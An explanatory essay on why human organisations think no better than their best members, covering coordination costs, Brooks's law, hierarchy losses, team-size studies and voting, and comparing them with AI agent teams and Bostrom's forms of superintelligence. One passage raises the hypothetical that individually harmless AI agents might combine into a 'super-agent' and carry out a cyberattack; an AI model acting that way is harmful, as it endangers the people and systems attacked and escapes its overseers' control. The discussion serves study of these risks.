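# Limits on Thinking in Human Organisations, and Which of Them an AI System Would Escape

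## In what sense does an organisation think, and why compare it with an AI system?

An organisation is a group of people who divide work among themselves for a common purpose, such as a company, a ministry, an army or a research laboratory. It gathers information, reasons and decides through its members. Together, these activities are called organisational cognition. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in it because organisations already do intellectual work that no single person can do. Studying them could help show what a system more capable than a person might achieve, and what might limit it.

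Organisations are far better than individuals at some tasks and hardly better at others. Boeing's engineers together can design a much better airliner than any one of them could alone. Now imagine that a company of Microsoft's size had to win a game of Go in 2010, some years before computer programs could beat the best professionals. It could find the strongest player on its staff and let that person choose the moves. Tens of thousands of colleagues would add very little, and the company would probably lose to the world champion. (Nobody ran this experiment, though Garry Kasparov did once beat a large online crowd at chess.)

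Work on the airliner is decomposable, meaning that people can split it into parts, do the parts separately and then join them. Choosing a move in Go cannot be divided this way, because even if colleagues each explore a different continuation, somebody still has to judge which of the resulting positions is best, and the champion is better at that judgement.

Other tasks are hard to divide because they are serial, meaning that their steps must be done one after another. Checking 12,000 invoices at five minutes each takes one clerk 1,000 hours but a hundred clerks only ten, because the invoices can be checked separately. But if a firm calculates a satellite's path in 1,000 five-minute steps, each step starts from the position the previous step produced. The calculation takes about 83 hours, and ninety-nine extra clerks would not shorten it.

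"Fast" can therefore refer to throughput, which is how much work a system completes in a given time, or to latency, which is how long it takes to respond to one question or event. The hundred clerks raise throughput from 12 invoices an hour to 1,200, but each invoice still takes five minutes. A system can also have high throughput and be slow to respond. A one-terabyte disk that spends two days in the post delivers its contents at an average of about 46 megabits per second. An old dial-up line, at 0.056 megabits per second, would need four and a half years to deliver the same data, but its first byte would arrive almost at once instead of after two days.

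Large organisations are more like the disk. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the example of somebody stealing chewing gum from a branch of the American retailer Target. An employee can react as quickly as any other person could, but any problem-solving that Target as a company did about theft, through procedures and incentives, probably happened months or years earlier.

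### Three proposed limits

The usual explanations for why organisations do not think better are group size, the intelligence of their smartest members and the speed of human communication.

Group size matters because people who work together have to divide the work, explain it to each other, check it and combine the results. This coordination tends to take more time and effort as people join. It limits groups most on tasks that can be split into parts, because those are the tasks on which a larger group could otherwise do better.

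An organisation is limited by the intelligence of its smartest members on tasks that depend on a single idea or judgement. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety, suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity. Nobody can test this guess, but it illustrates the claim that, on such tasks, many people of ordinary ability cannot replace one person of exceptional ability. The same limit applies to choosing between ideas, since a firm gains nothing from a junior employee's brilliant proposal if its managers cannot tell that it is brilliant.

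Slow communication limits tasks whose parts depend on one another. If a change to the wing alters the load on the landing gear, the wing team has to tell the landing-gear team, in speech or writing, and wait for an answer. Serial work that passes between people is slowed most, because every handover adds a delay. The speed of human thought is a more basic limit, and it slows a serial task even when one person does all the work. AISafety.info gives the example of programming an operating system, which no number of people could ever do in one minute.

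Most real work mixes these kinds of task, so a company can be superhuman in one department and ordinary in the next. Companies inherit general abilities from their staff, such as planning across many fields and modelling what customers and rivals will do. They can also pool forecasts through an internal prediction market, in which employees bet on an outcome and the price serves as a joint estimate, though few companies do this. No comparable method exists for combining many people's judgement about strategy, and outsiders can often see a better plan than the one a company is following. In this respect, corporate strategy looks more like Go than like airliner design. A company also can't do much to improve the brains of its employees, which it relies on for thinking. It can hire, train and reorganise, but reorganising sometimes only produces more bureaucracy.

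### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Whether an organisation counts as a "superintelligence" depends on the standard, and Bostrom (1998) set a high one in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, including original scientific work, good sense and dealing with other people. He argued that companies and the scientific community do not qualify because they are not intellects and, in many fields, perform much worse than one human brain. His example was that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

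The complaint about performance is the stronger of the two. Bostrom's definition lets an ensemble of networked computers qualify, so having many separate parts cannot disqualify a company. The conversation example, however, concerns latency, which an observer could measure.

In the later book Bostrom divided superintelligence into three forms, which *Superintelligence 5* summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster.
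- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact. It does best on tasks that split into parallel parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

Each form is suited to different tasks, which Bostrom calls its direct reach. He argues that any of the three could eventually produce the other two, so their indirect reach is the same.

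AISafety.info places corporations nearest to the collective form of superintelligence. They can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but they have neither superhuman speed nor superhuman quality. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner. AISafety.info suggests that a fast intelligence could do anything a comparable collective could, and at least as well. A possible exception is that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but the guide discounts this because one fast system could also try different approaches at different times. That seems right in principle, though it assumes the system can vary its approach as much as a group can.

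Present-day corporations are collective, but Bostrom does not count them as collective superintelligences. He reserves that term for a system that vastly outperforms every current collective intelligence, and every other cognitive system, across many very general domains. "Current" here means the early twenty-first century. Humanity's collective intelligence has grown by very large factors over history and prehistory, and he allows that today's level might approach superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, the age of the ice sheets and the earliest humans. Without a fixed date, the term would already fit modern civilisation and would not identify anything new.

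An objection to this is that if something momentous happens once a system reaches a given level of intelligence, it should also happen when an organisation reaches that level, and a threshold that changes over time cannot explain why it hasn't. The best reply is probably that we shouldn't look for a single level. A company can have far greater throughput than any person but no better judgement than its best employee, and what it can do in the world depends on both.

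### The view that superintelligence is already here

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argued in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012) that people already share the planet with artificial intelligent agents, namely corporations. He started from a standard textbook definition of an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Corporations have goals, make plans and use their resources to carry them out. They keep some of their knowledge in databases and memos, but most of it in the minds and skills of their members. They reason partly through fixed business processes and partly through individual decisions that other members then check against the company's goals.

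Kuipers argued that a large corporation is a separate agent from even its most powerful member. His example was Apple, which fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. He said this would have been impossible if the two were the same agent. The example supports separateness but is little evidence of intelligence, since the textbook definition of an agent is loose enough to include a thermostat. Kuipers himself conceded that a corporation has no imagination of its own and has to borrow it from people like Jobs, which is close to saying that its smartest members set the limit on its intelligence.

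In a November 2025 talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, the Microsoft Research economist Glen Weyl said that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures all have capabilities that humans lack on their own, and that superintelligence in this sense is thousands of years old. One of his examples was Kaizen, the Japanese system of continuous improvement in factories. Workers who received well-chosen information about the wider production process could improve their own step of it. Nobody can teach every line worker everything about making a car, so managers have to guess which information matters most. Weyl meant this as a case of collective intelligence, and it is one, but it also shows a firm limiting what it communicates because communication takes time and effort.

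A good part of this disagreement is about where to set the bar. *Superminds Test* (2026), a study of large societies of AI agents, uses a minimal definition of collective intelligence:

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is what member i produces alone when given the task x, I is the structure through which the members interact, and g is what the group produces. The group shows collective intelligence if its result is better than that of its best member working alone. Boeing easily meets this standard, while the Go-playing company barely meets it or does not meet it at all. Weyl's examples also meet it, but the standard is low because a group only has to outperform its best member on one task, by any margin. Bostrom's 1998 standard requires a large margin in practically every field, and no existing organisation comes close to meeting it.

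Weyl also concludes that, whether or not we use the word, engineers who separate digital systems from people make those systems less useful, and dangerous because they lose the feedback that would keep them stable. Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and It's Social*, an account of a second lecture, describes his aim as institutions in which human and machine intelligence circulate together. Even if we accept that aim, we can still ask what would happen if somebody built a separate system.

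People also compare corporations with AI by their goals, but this comparison doesn't show how capable either one is, and the three limits concern capability. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that fears of a superintelligence that pursues one aim and ignores everything else really describe modern capitalism. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a largely critical reply, agreed that both are non-human optimisers, meaning processes that push relentlessly towards some target.

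### Why compare organisations with AI systems

A present-day AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model behaves. The weights are stored in computer files, so anyone who has the files can load them onto more machines.

The running instances of a model are copies with the same weights, so they begin with the same skills and blind spots, even if they then receive different instructions and read different documents.

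An agent is a copy that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. An agent team is several agents that work on one task and exchange messages or results.

The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. It has to hold instructions, documents, messages from other agents and the record of the agent's own work. When something drops out, the agent cannot use it until a tool or message brings it back. Reading text in the context window does not change the model's weights, so what one copy finds out does not automatically reach the others.

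Enough AI copies or agents working for a common purpose, with no people doing or managing the work, form an AI organisation. Kuipers imagined a corporation "with no humans at all, workers or even shareholders", perhaps in finance. The idea has since become more central to how people in the field picture advanced AI. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites a phrase from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning countless highly intelligent models that complete weeks-long tasks without supervision and work with one another. A country is an organisation, so this description already assumes that the models can coordinate.

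*From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats such coordination as one plausible route from AI of roughly human generality to superintelligence, with fully automated corporations as an example. It attributes the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work, which gets round the limited bandwidth of one person, and to specialisation, which supplies a diversity that a uniform group cannot match. Copying a model clearly provides workers for parallel work, but it is much less clear whether workers with identical weights can supply the diversity.

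The comparison matters for safety as well, because a group may behave in ways that no member would. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) considers when it makes sense to treat a group as a single agent, as people do when they say a company is pursuing a new strategy. It raises the concern that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals and capabilities that none of them has alone. For instance, individually harmless agents might combine their abilities to carry out a cyberattack.

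The comparison has limits. Agent teams divide work, develop routines and produce joint results, but *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) denies that they are organisations in the same sense as human ones. Human organisations depend on motivation, identity and trust, whereas agent teams depend on context, memory, tools and the checking of results, so a company's organisation chart may be a poor plan for a team of agents. Specialisation, parallel work and mutual checking still require coordination in such a team, and they are worthwhile only if their benefits outweigh the effort agents put into giving one another the right context.

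## Why does each added person contribute less?

The time and effort that a group spends on coordination, known as its coordination cost, can grow faster than the group itself, because it depends on how many pairs of people have to deal with each other. In a group of n people, each person can pair up with n − 1 others. Multiplying the two gives n(n − 1), but that counts every pair twice, once from each side, so the number of pairs is

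n(n − 1)/2

Five people form 10 pairs, 50 form 1,225, and 1,000 form 499,500. The largest group has 200 times as many members as the smallest, but almost 50,000 times as many pairs.

A simple model turns pairs into hours. Suppose that everybody works 40 hours a week and has to spend half an hour of it with each colleague (both numbers are invented). Each person then has 40 − 0.5(n − 1) hours left for the work itself, and the whole group has

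n(40 − 0.5(n − 1))

| People | Pairs | Hours each person spends on coordination | Useful hours for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 190 |
| 20 | 190 | 9.5 | 610 |
| 40 | 780 | 19.5 | 820 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 29.5 | 630 |
| 81 | 3,240 | 40 | 0 |

Each added person contributes less than the one before. The nth person adds 41 − n hours to the total, so the 10th adds 31 hours, the 30th adds 11, the 41st adds nothing and the 42nd reduces the total by an hour. The total peaks at 820 hours, with 40 or 41 people, when about half of all time goes on coordination. A group of 81 does nothing but coordinate. This happens even if each newcomer is as able and hard-working as everyone else, because every existing colleague then has one more person to talk to.

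Reducing the time spent on coordination moves the peak but doesn't remove it. If dealing with each colleague takes a quarter of an hour instead of half an hour, the best size and the maximum both roughly double, to 80 or 81 people and 1,620 hours. The model's most doubtful assumption is that everyone has to deal with everyone else, and most ways of organising people are attempts to avoid that.

### Brooks's law

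Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's Operating System/360 in the 1960s. His book *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) states what programmers call Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." One reason he gave is that new people need training, which takes more effort the more of them there are. The other is that communication between the people responsible for different parts grows with the number of pairs of people. Training delays a late project further because the only people who can provide it are already behind.

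Brooks describes a job that should take three programmers four months, or twelve person-months. The first quarter takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, which calls for four and a half people, so the manager adds two. One of the original three spends the third month training them, which leaves only two people working. At the end of that month, seven person-months of work remain, but five people can do only five in the month that is left.

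The project will miss its deadline, but training the newcomers doesn't by itself make it any later. The original three would have finished at the end of the fifth month, while the larger team would finish after about 4.4 months if training were the only extra work. The law therefore depends on the other sources of extra work Brooks mentioned. Dividing three people's work among five wastes some of what they have already done, and testing takes longer. In this example, the extra people delay the project only if these add more than three person-months of work. Brooks judged that the project would be just as late as if nobody had joined, but he offered no measurements, and he introduced the law as "oversimplifying outrageously".

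How much people need to communicate also depends on how they divide the work. Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law*, an explanatory article, quotes a study by Capiluppi and Adams (2009) of KDE, a large free-software project. They found that about 300 developers needed only as much communication as ten had needed earlier. Defenders of free software credit modular code, which is split into sections that people can work on without consulting everyone else. Capiluppi and Adams concluded that Brooks's law still applied, but only among the project's core developers.

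On Operating System/360, every programmer had a copy of the whole project workbook, which grew to more than 10,000 pages. The computer scientist David Parnas thought that programmers would do better if each module had a well-defined interface and hid its inner workings from everyone outside it. In *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, Brooks (1995) admitted that he had once dismissed this idea as a "recipe for disaster" and that Parnas had been right. However, he added that programmers who don't know what lies behind an interface may misunderstand what it does.

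### What a hierarchy saves and what it loses

A hierarchy removes most of the pairs. Everyone except the person at the top reports to one manager, so the number of links is one fewer than the number of people. If every manager has eight subordinates, 32,768 workers need 4,096 managers, who need 512 above them, then 64, then eight and finally one. That makes five levels of management and 4,681 managers.

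The workers alone would form about 537 million pairs, whereas the whole hierarchy has 37,448 links. If each link still takes half an hour a week, a worker spends half an hour on links and a middle manager spends four and a half hours. Even if we treat all the managers' time as overhead, about 86% of the organisation's hours go into the work itself, compared with only about half in the unmanaged group of 40.

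However, information from a worker now has to pass through five levels to reach the top. If 90% of what matters survives each level, 0.9⁵ or 59% arrives. The 90% is an illustrative assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. At 95% per level, 77% would arrive, and at 80%, 33% would. A firm could cut levels by giving each manager more subordinates. With 32 each, three levels are enough and 73% arrives, but a middle manager then spends 16.5 hours a week on links and probably takes in less of what each subordinate says.

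Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used this kind of loss to explain why firms do not grow for ever. In his model, α is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If each manager has s subordinates and there are n levels, including the workers' level, output is proportional to (αs)ⁿ⁻¹. With α at 0.9 and s at 8, an extra level multiplies the number of workers by 8 but output by only 7.2. The firm pays all the workers in full, and it pays the managers above them more, so at some point another level costs more than it brings in.

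Williamson's evidence that losses build up came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one chain, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous version, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Losses in a firm are probably smaller, because people can send the original document to several levels at once or ask what somebody meant.

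*Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy*, a study based on 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments, suggests that no single value of α fits every kind of control. Control by results, in which managers measure what people produce, passed through three levels with relatively little loss. Control over how people behave at work showed almost no consistency between levels, apparently because it depends on local conditions. This fits everyday experience, since a sales figure is easier to pass upwards intact than an explanation of why customers are leaving. But the questionnaires recorded how people described their supervision and did not track how much of a message got through.

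Other economists have modelled the time a hierarchy takes to process information, even when nothing gets lost. Radner's *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993) treats managers as processors doing simple operations such as addition. Suppose a firm needs the total of 1,024 sales figures and adding one figure takes a minute. One person needs 1,024 minutes. Thirty-two people can add 32 figures each and then merge their subtotals in pairs over five rounds, which takes 37 minutes. With 512 people the job takes 11 minutes, and adding more people cannot shorten it, because the rounds of merging must happen one after another.

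*The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994) added the benefits of specialisation. People process a given type of information faster if they handle it often, so a firm gains by giving each type to a specialist. But the specialists then have to tell somebody what they found, which also takes time. Adding specialists is worthwhile only while it saves more time in processing than it adds in communication.

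In these models, higher managers mostly combine what comes up from below. In Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), they instead solve the problems that workers can't. If each worker meets 100 problems a week, solves 90 and passes on ten, a specialist who can deal with 100 problems a week can serve ten workers. If each specialist also solves 90% of what reaches her, one expert above them can serve ten specialists and, through them, a hundred workers. The expert sees only one problem in a hundred, and the firm doesn't need to train everyone to the expert's standard.

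Passing hard problems up a hierarchy makes good use of scarce ability, which suggests that hierarchy does more than limit the harm done by an organisation's size. It works only if people recognise when they can't solve a problem, because a worker who wrongly believes she has solved one won't pass it on.

### Employees who pursue their own ends

Williamson's losses occur even when everyone wants what the boss wants. In practice employees also want leisure, promotion, bigger budgets and a quiet life, and larger groups give them more room to pursue these. Suppose ten partners share their profits equally, and one of them considers an extra hour of work that would earn the firm £60. She would do all the work but receive only £6, or 60 pence if there were a hundred partners.

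People may also distort information on purpose. A department head whose budget depends on a forecast has a reason to make the forecast look good, and her manager may have the same reason not to correct it. Members of a group also spend time bargaining over who does what. The economist Mancur Olson, whom Effectiviology also quotes, pointed out that they have an incentive to keep negotiating until they have spread the burden widely, and that agreement gets harder as the group grows.

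Firms respond with supervision, but supervisors have aims of their own and need supervising too. Whether this limits a firm's size depends on how the supervision works. *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz, 1978) showed that if employees can't tell when they are being monitored, the number of levels in the hierarchy doesn't limit the firm's size. If they can tell, the number of levels may limit it, because employees can save their effort for when they are watched. This contradicts the idea that every extra level must reduce control, though the result comes from a model, not from observing firms. *On Control Losses in Hierarchies* (1996), a survey of such models, says that most of them assume a firm can observe its supervisors' effort, at least imperfectly, but that assumption is optimistic for a large company.

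### Lost effort and lost coordination in experiments

In the 1880s Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, measured how hard men pulled on a rope alone and in groups, and he published the results in 1913. On average, each man pulled 93% as hard in a group of two as a man did alone, 77% as hard in a group of four and 49% as hard in a group of eight. Eight men together therefore pulled about 3.9 times as hard as one man, and no harder than seven.

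The psychologist Ivan Steiner introduced the standard way of describing such results in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972). He called the gap between what a group's members could achieve at best and what they do achieve "process loss". Some of the loss comes from poor coordination, as when people pull at slightly different moments or in different directions. The rest comes from people being less motivated when they work in a group. Ringelmann's measurements can't separate the two.

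Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, found a way to separate lost effort from lost coordination. In real groups, force per person fell to 91% of solo force for two people, 82% for three and 78% for six. They then put a blindfolded participant at the front of the rope, with assistants behind who only pretended to pull. Coordination could not fail because nobody else was pulling, yet participants pulled at 90% of their solo force when they believed they had one partner and at about 85% when they believed they had more. This suggests that in groups of six, roughly 15 of the 22 percentage points lost came from reduced effort and about seven from poor coordination. The split is rough because it compares two separate experiments.

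The loss varies a good deal between tasks. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, fitted curves to human results for comparison with teams of AI agents, whose losses were much steeper. In a 1979 shouting experiment with groups of up to six, total output grew roughly as the square root of the number of people, so four people made about twice as much noise as one. The mildest decline came from a 2016 study by Mao and colleagues, in which groups of up to 32 people mapped the effects of a disaster from online messages. On the fitted curve, 32 people produce about 23 times as much as one.

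Mao and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion from their data. People in teams put in less effort than people working alone, but they collaborated more as the teams grew, and the largest teams outperformed the same number of independent workers. People pulling a rope don't get these gains, because they can't contribute ideas or correct mistakes.

Extra members do not always improve intellectual work either. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey of older research, includes a 1952 experiment by Taylor and Faust with problems like those in the game "twenty questions". Groups did better than individuals, but groups of four did not do detectably better than groups of two.

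### Large teams in software and science

Experiments like these last minutes or hours and involve a few dozen people at most. Software projects can be studied over longer periods, because shared repositories record every change and who made it. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) sampled 201 projects from the code-hosting site GitHub, with teams of two to 1,711 people. When a team was twice as large, average output per member was 22% to 30% lower, after controlling for how many colleagues' code each person edited and what share of the edits were to other people's code. The larger team would therefore produce 1.4 to 1.56 times as much in total, so each added person still increases output on average, but by a smaller amount.

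Team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation in output per member. Of eight measures of productivity, six were highest for a team of one, and the other two peaked at seven and 19 people. (AI agents have shown a similar peak: in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) found that agents building web applications used the least text per agent in groups of about eight.) Editing other people's code was associated with lower productivity, as we would expect if some of the loss comes from having to understand their work.

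The way researchers count the members of such a team can distort its output per member. Gote and colleagues counted anyone who changed the code within a 42-week period, so a volunteer who corrected one spelling mistake counted as one member, the same as a full-time developer. If popular projects attract more casual volunteers, output per member will fall as a project grows, even if nobody becomes less productive.

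Choices of this kind have led researchers to opposite conclusions. Two teams at ETH Zurich had already studied GitHub projects with seemingly similar methods. Sornette and colleagues found that output grew faster than team size in 104 of 164 projects, while Scholtes and colleagues found that it grew more slowly in all 58 of theirs. In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), Maillart and Sornette attributed the difference to the choice of projects, since Scholtes's team had picked only projects with more than 50 developers and most of their own were smaller.

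In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) tested that explanation by applying each team's method to the other's projects. The choice of projects explained only part of the disagreement, and the measurement methods mattered more. Sornette's team had kept only statistically strong results, which removed slopes close to zero and raised the average. The results from Scholtes's team depended heavily on the first few days of each project. The teams had also defined membership differently, one counting people active in a five-day window and the other everyone active over 295 days.

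Commercial data are no more conclusive. Gut and Goldman report that Lavazza and colleagues studied industry projects and, in most cases, could not establish with confidence whether larger projects were more or less efficient. The evidence seems sufficient to conclude that output per person usually falls in large open-source teams, but not to give a precise rate for software in general.

In science, team size seems to affect the kind of result as well as the amount. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*. They called a paper disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the earlier work it had built on, which suggests it had replaced that work. They called it developing if later papers cited both. Disruptiveness fell as teams grew from one person to 50, by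 about 70 percentile points for papers, 50 for software products and 30 for patents.

The study doesn't show that large teams are worse, since fields need people to develop ideas as well as to replace them, and some projects, such as particle detectors, are beyond any small team. It also doesn't prove that adding people makes a team less original, because scientists may form large teams for problems that are already well defined. The measure also makes papers with long reference lists look less disruptive, because later authors have more chances to cite something on those lists. Still, the pattern matches what coordination costs would predict, because a plan has to be fairly clear before fifty people can divide it among themselves, and really new ideas are seldom that clear at the start.

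### Is there a natural limit to the size of a group?

The best-known candidate for such a limit is Dunbar's number, about 150. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared the relative size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, with typical group size across primates. In *Coevolution of Neocortical Size, Group Size and Language in Humans* (1993), he used the trend to predict a group size of about 148 for humans, and argued that one person can maintain stable relationships with roughly that many people.

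In *"Dunbar's Number" Deconstructed* (2021), Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind repeated the calculation with newer data and with methods that allow for how closely the species are related. One method gave average group sizes between 69 and 109, with 95% confidence intervals as wide as 4 to 520. Another gave averages between 16 and 42, with intervals as wide as 2 to 336. They concluded that naming any one number was futile. People may well have some limit on how many others they can know, but we can't tell what it is from primate brains.

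Even a precise figure would not limit the size of an organisation, because employees don't need a personal relationship with every colleague. Walmart has about 2.1 million employees and Amazon about 1.5 million. If each manager has eight subordinates, seven levels of management are enough for 2.1 million workers. If each level passed on 90% of what matters, only 48% would get from the shop floor to the top, yet Walmart is the largest private employer in the world. Either less is lost at each level, or Walmart's top managers can run the company without most of the detail.

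Canback's *Limits of Firm Size* describes a puzzle for economists. If size had no disadvantages, each industry would end up with a single firm. If every industry had one best firm size, a growing economy would need more and more firms of that size. Neither is happening. Part of the answer is presumably that the disadvantages of size depend on how much the members need from one another. Walmart can employ two million people because a cashier in Texas hardly ever needs anything from a cashier in Ohio, whereas a team designing an aircraft wing would run into trouble at a tiny fraction of that number.

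## How far can a group outperform its smartest member?

The need to coordinate limits how much work a group gets done, but the quality of its best work depends on how it combines its members' abilities. Members can specialise in what they do best, all attempt the same problem and keep the best answer, or pool their judgements by voting or discussion.

### Specialisation

A rocket needs an engine, an airframe, a structure and electronics to steer it. Suppose a part works 99% of the time if a specialist designs it, and 80% of the time if the designer is an engineer working outside her speciality. If one engineer designs all four parts, only one of which is in her speciality, the rocket works 0.99 × 0.8³, or about 51%, of the time. If four specialists each design the part they know best, it works 0.99⁴, or about 96%, of the time.

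Specialising increases the range of tasks a group can do more than it improves how well the group does each one. A team of specialists is far better at building rockets than any of its members, but its engine is no better than its engine specialist could have designed alone. AI Impacts gives the example of a hospital, which can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person in it. But a hospital with 500 doctors performs its hardest operation about as well as its best surgeon does.

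Some judgements also fall outside every specialist's field. For example, somebody has to decide whether a more powerful engine is worth its extra weight, and the quality of that decision depends on who makes it.

### The best of many suggestions

If a problem cannot be divided, everyone can still suggest a solution, and the group can keep the best one. To see how much this helps, suppose that the quality of a suggestion follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. About two-thirds of suggestions then score between 80 and 120. If n people each make one independent suggestion, the best has an expected quality of

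100 + 20mₙ

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two people, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred, 3.24 for a thousand and 4.86 for a million. The best suggestion therefore averages 111 with two people, 131 with ten, 150 with a hundred, 165 with a thousand and 197 with a million. A second person adds 11 points, but going from 500 people to 1,000 adds only four.

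Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, simulated this model and reported averages of 107 for two people, about 125 for a hundred and about 135 for a thousand. He gave the standard deviation as 20, but his figures fit a standard deviation of 10 to 12. With 20, the gains are 1.6 to 2 times as large as he said. His main point still holds, because adding people brings smaller and smaller gains whatever the standard deviation.

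In the model, if one exceptional person's suggestions average 140, it takes 28 average people for their best suggestion to be as good, on average, as her typical one. It takes about 440 people if her suggestions average 160, and about two million if they average 200.

By this arithmetic, one person who made a thousand independent attempts would do as well as a thousand people making one each, but would take longer. In practice, one person's attempts tend to resemble each other, so it helps to have other people try too.

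Colleagues' suggestions resemble each other too, because they have often read the same books and learned the same methods. Suppose the quality of any two suggestions has a correlation of ρ. We can split each suggestion's quality into a part that everyone shares and an individual part. Choosing among suggestions can't improve the shared part. The individual part has a standard deviation of 20√(1 − ρ), so the gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.5, a hundred people reach 135 instead of 150.

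The group also has to identify the best suggestion. If its ratings of the suggestions correlate with their true quality at r, the gain shrinks again, by a factor of r. This is because the top-rated suggestion owes its position partly to quality and partly to errors in the ratings. The expected quality of the chosen suggestion is then

100 + 20mₙ · r√(1 − ρ)

| People | Independent suggestions, perfect judge | ρ = 0.5, perfect judge | ρ = 0.5, r = 0.5 |
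|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 104 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 | 111 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 118 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 123 |
| 1,000,000 | 197 | 169 | 134 |

The values of 0.5 are only illustrations, but with both corrections applied, a million people choose a suggestion barely better than the one ten people would choose if their suggestions were independent and their judgement perfect.

One reason for caution is that the scale is arbitrary. An idea that scores 150 isn't necessarily worth 50% more than one that scores 100. If value doubled with every ten points, the idea at 150 would be worth 32 times as much as the one at 100, and an idea at 165 about 90 times as much. A drug company may sensibly pay hundreds of chemists to look for one slightly better molecule, even though each extra chemist adds little to the expected score.

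### Why recognising a good idea may be the tighter limit

Adding people to a group produces more suggestions, but it doesn't improve the judgement of whoever chooses between them. Suppose a hundred people each make an independent suggestion, and the quality of suggestions is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If the judge's ratings correlate with actual quality at r = 0.5, the chosen suggestion will average 125. A perfect judge would raise this to 150. To reach 150 with the original judge, the group would need more than two million people.

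How serious this is depends on the task. Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Anyone can try a suggested password, and programmers can run suggested code against tests, so r is close to 1. Engineers can test a rocket by launching it, but that is an expensive way to find a mistake, and spotting the mistake on a blueprint takes much the same skill as designing a good rocket. A company considering a merger can't run a test at all.

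Judges are probably least reliable with the very best ideas, because those are the least like anything they have seen. The standard example comes from Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game surprised the professionals who were watching, and a commentator took it for a mistake, but it proved pivotal and AlphaGo won the game. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, said on Google Arts & Culture that no experienced human player would ever have played it. AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a player would choose it.

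Suppose we take this number literally and ask 50,000 strong players, independently, for a move. About five would suggest move 37, and the chance that at least one would is over 99%. The group would still reject the move, because nearly everybody else would prefer something more conventional, and the teachers and champions could explain why.

The example doesn't prove that people can never recognise such a move. Lee played the 78th move of the fourth game, to which Google DeepMind gives the same odds, one in 10,000, and he won that game. But he didn't have to persuade a committee.

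Experiments with ordinary people show a similar weakness. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) asked groups of four, and four people working separately, to infer rules from evidence. The groups recognised correct hypotheses only as well as the second-best of the four individuals, but matched the best individual at rejecting implausible ones. In a laboratory game about buying a company, groups whose members disagreed tended to settle on the median proposal instead of the best one. They beat individuals in an easy version and did worse than individuals in a harder one.

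### When a vote beats an expert

A group without a reliable judge can let everybody vote. The classic argument for this is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that n people (an odd number) vote on a question with two possible answers, and that each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

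where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. If p is above one half, P approaches 1 as the group grows. With p at 0.6, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75% and a majority of 101 about 98%. An expert who is right 90% of the time would beat the group of 11, but not a group of more than about 40.

The theorem also implies that voting makes a group worse on questions where most people are misled, as they would have been about AlphaGo's move 37. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

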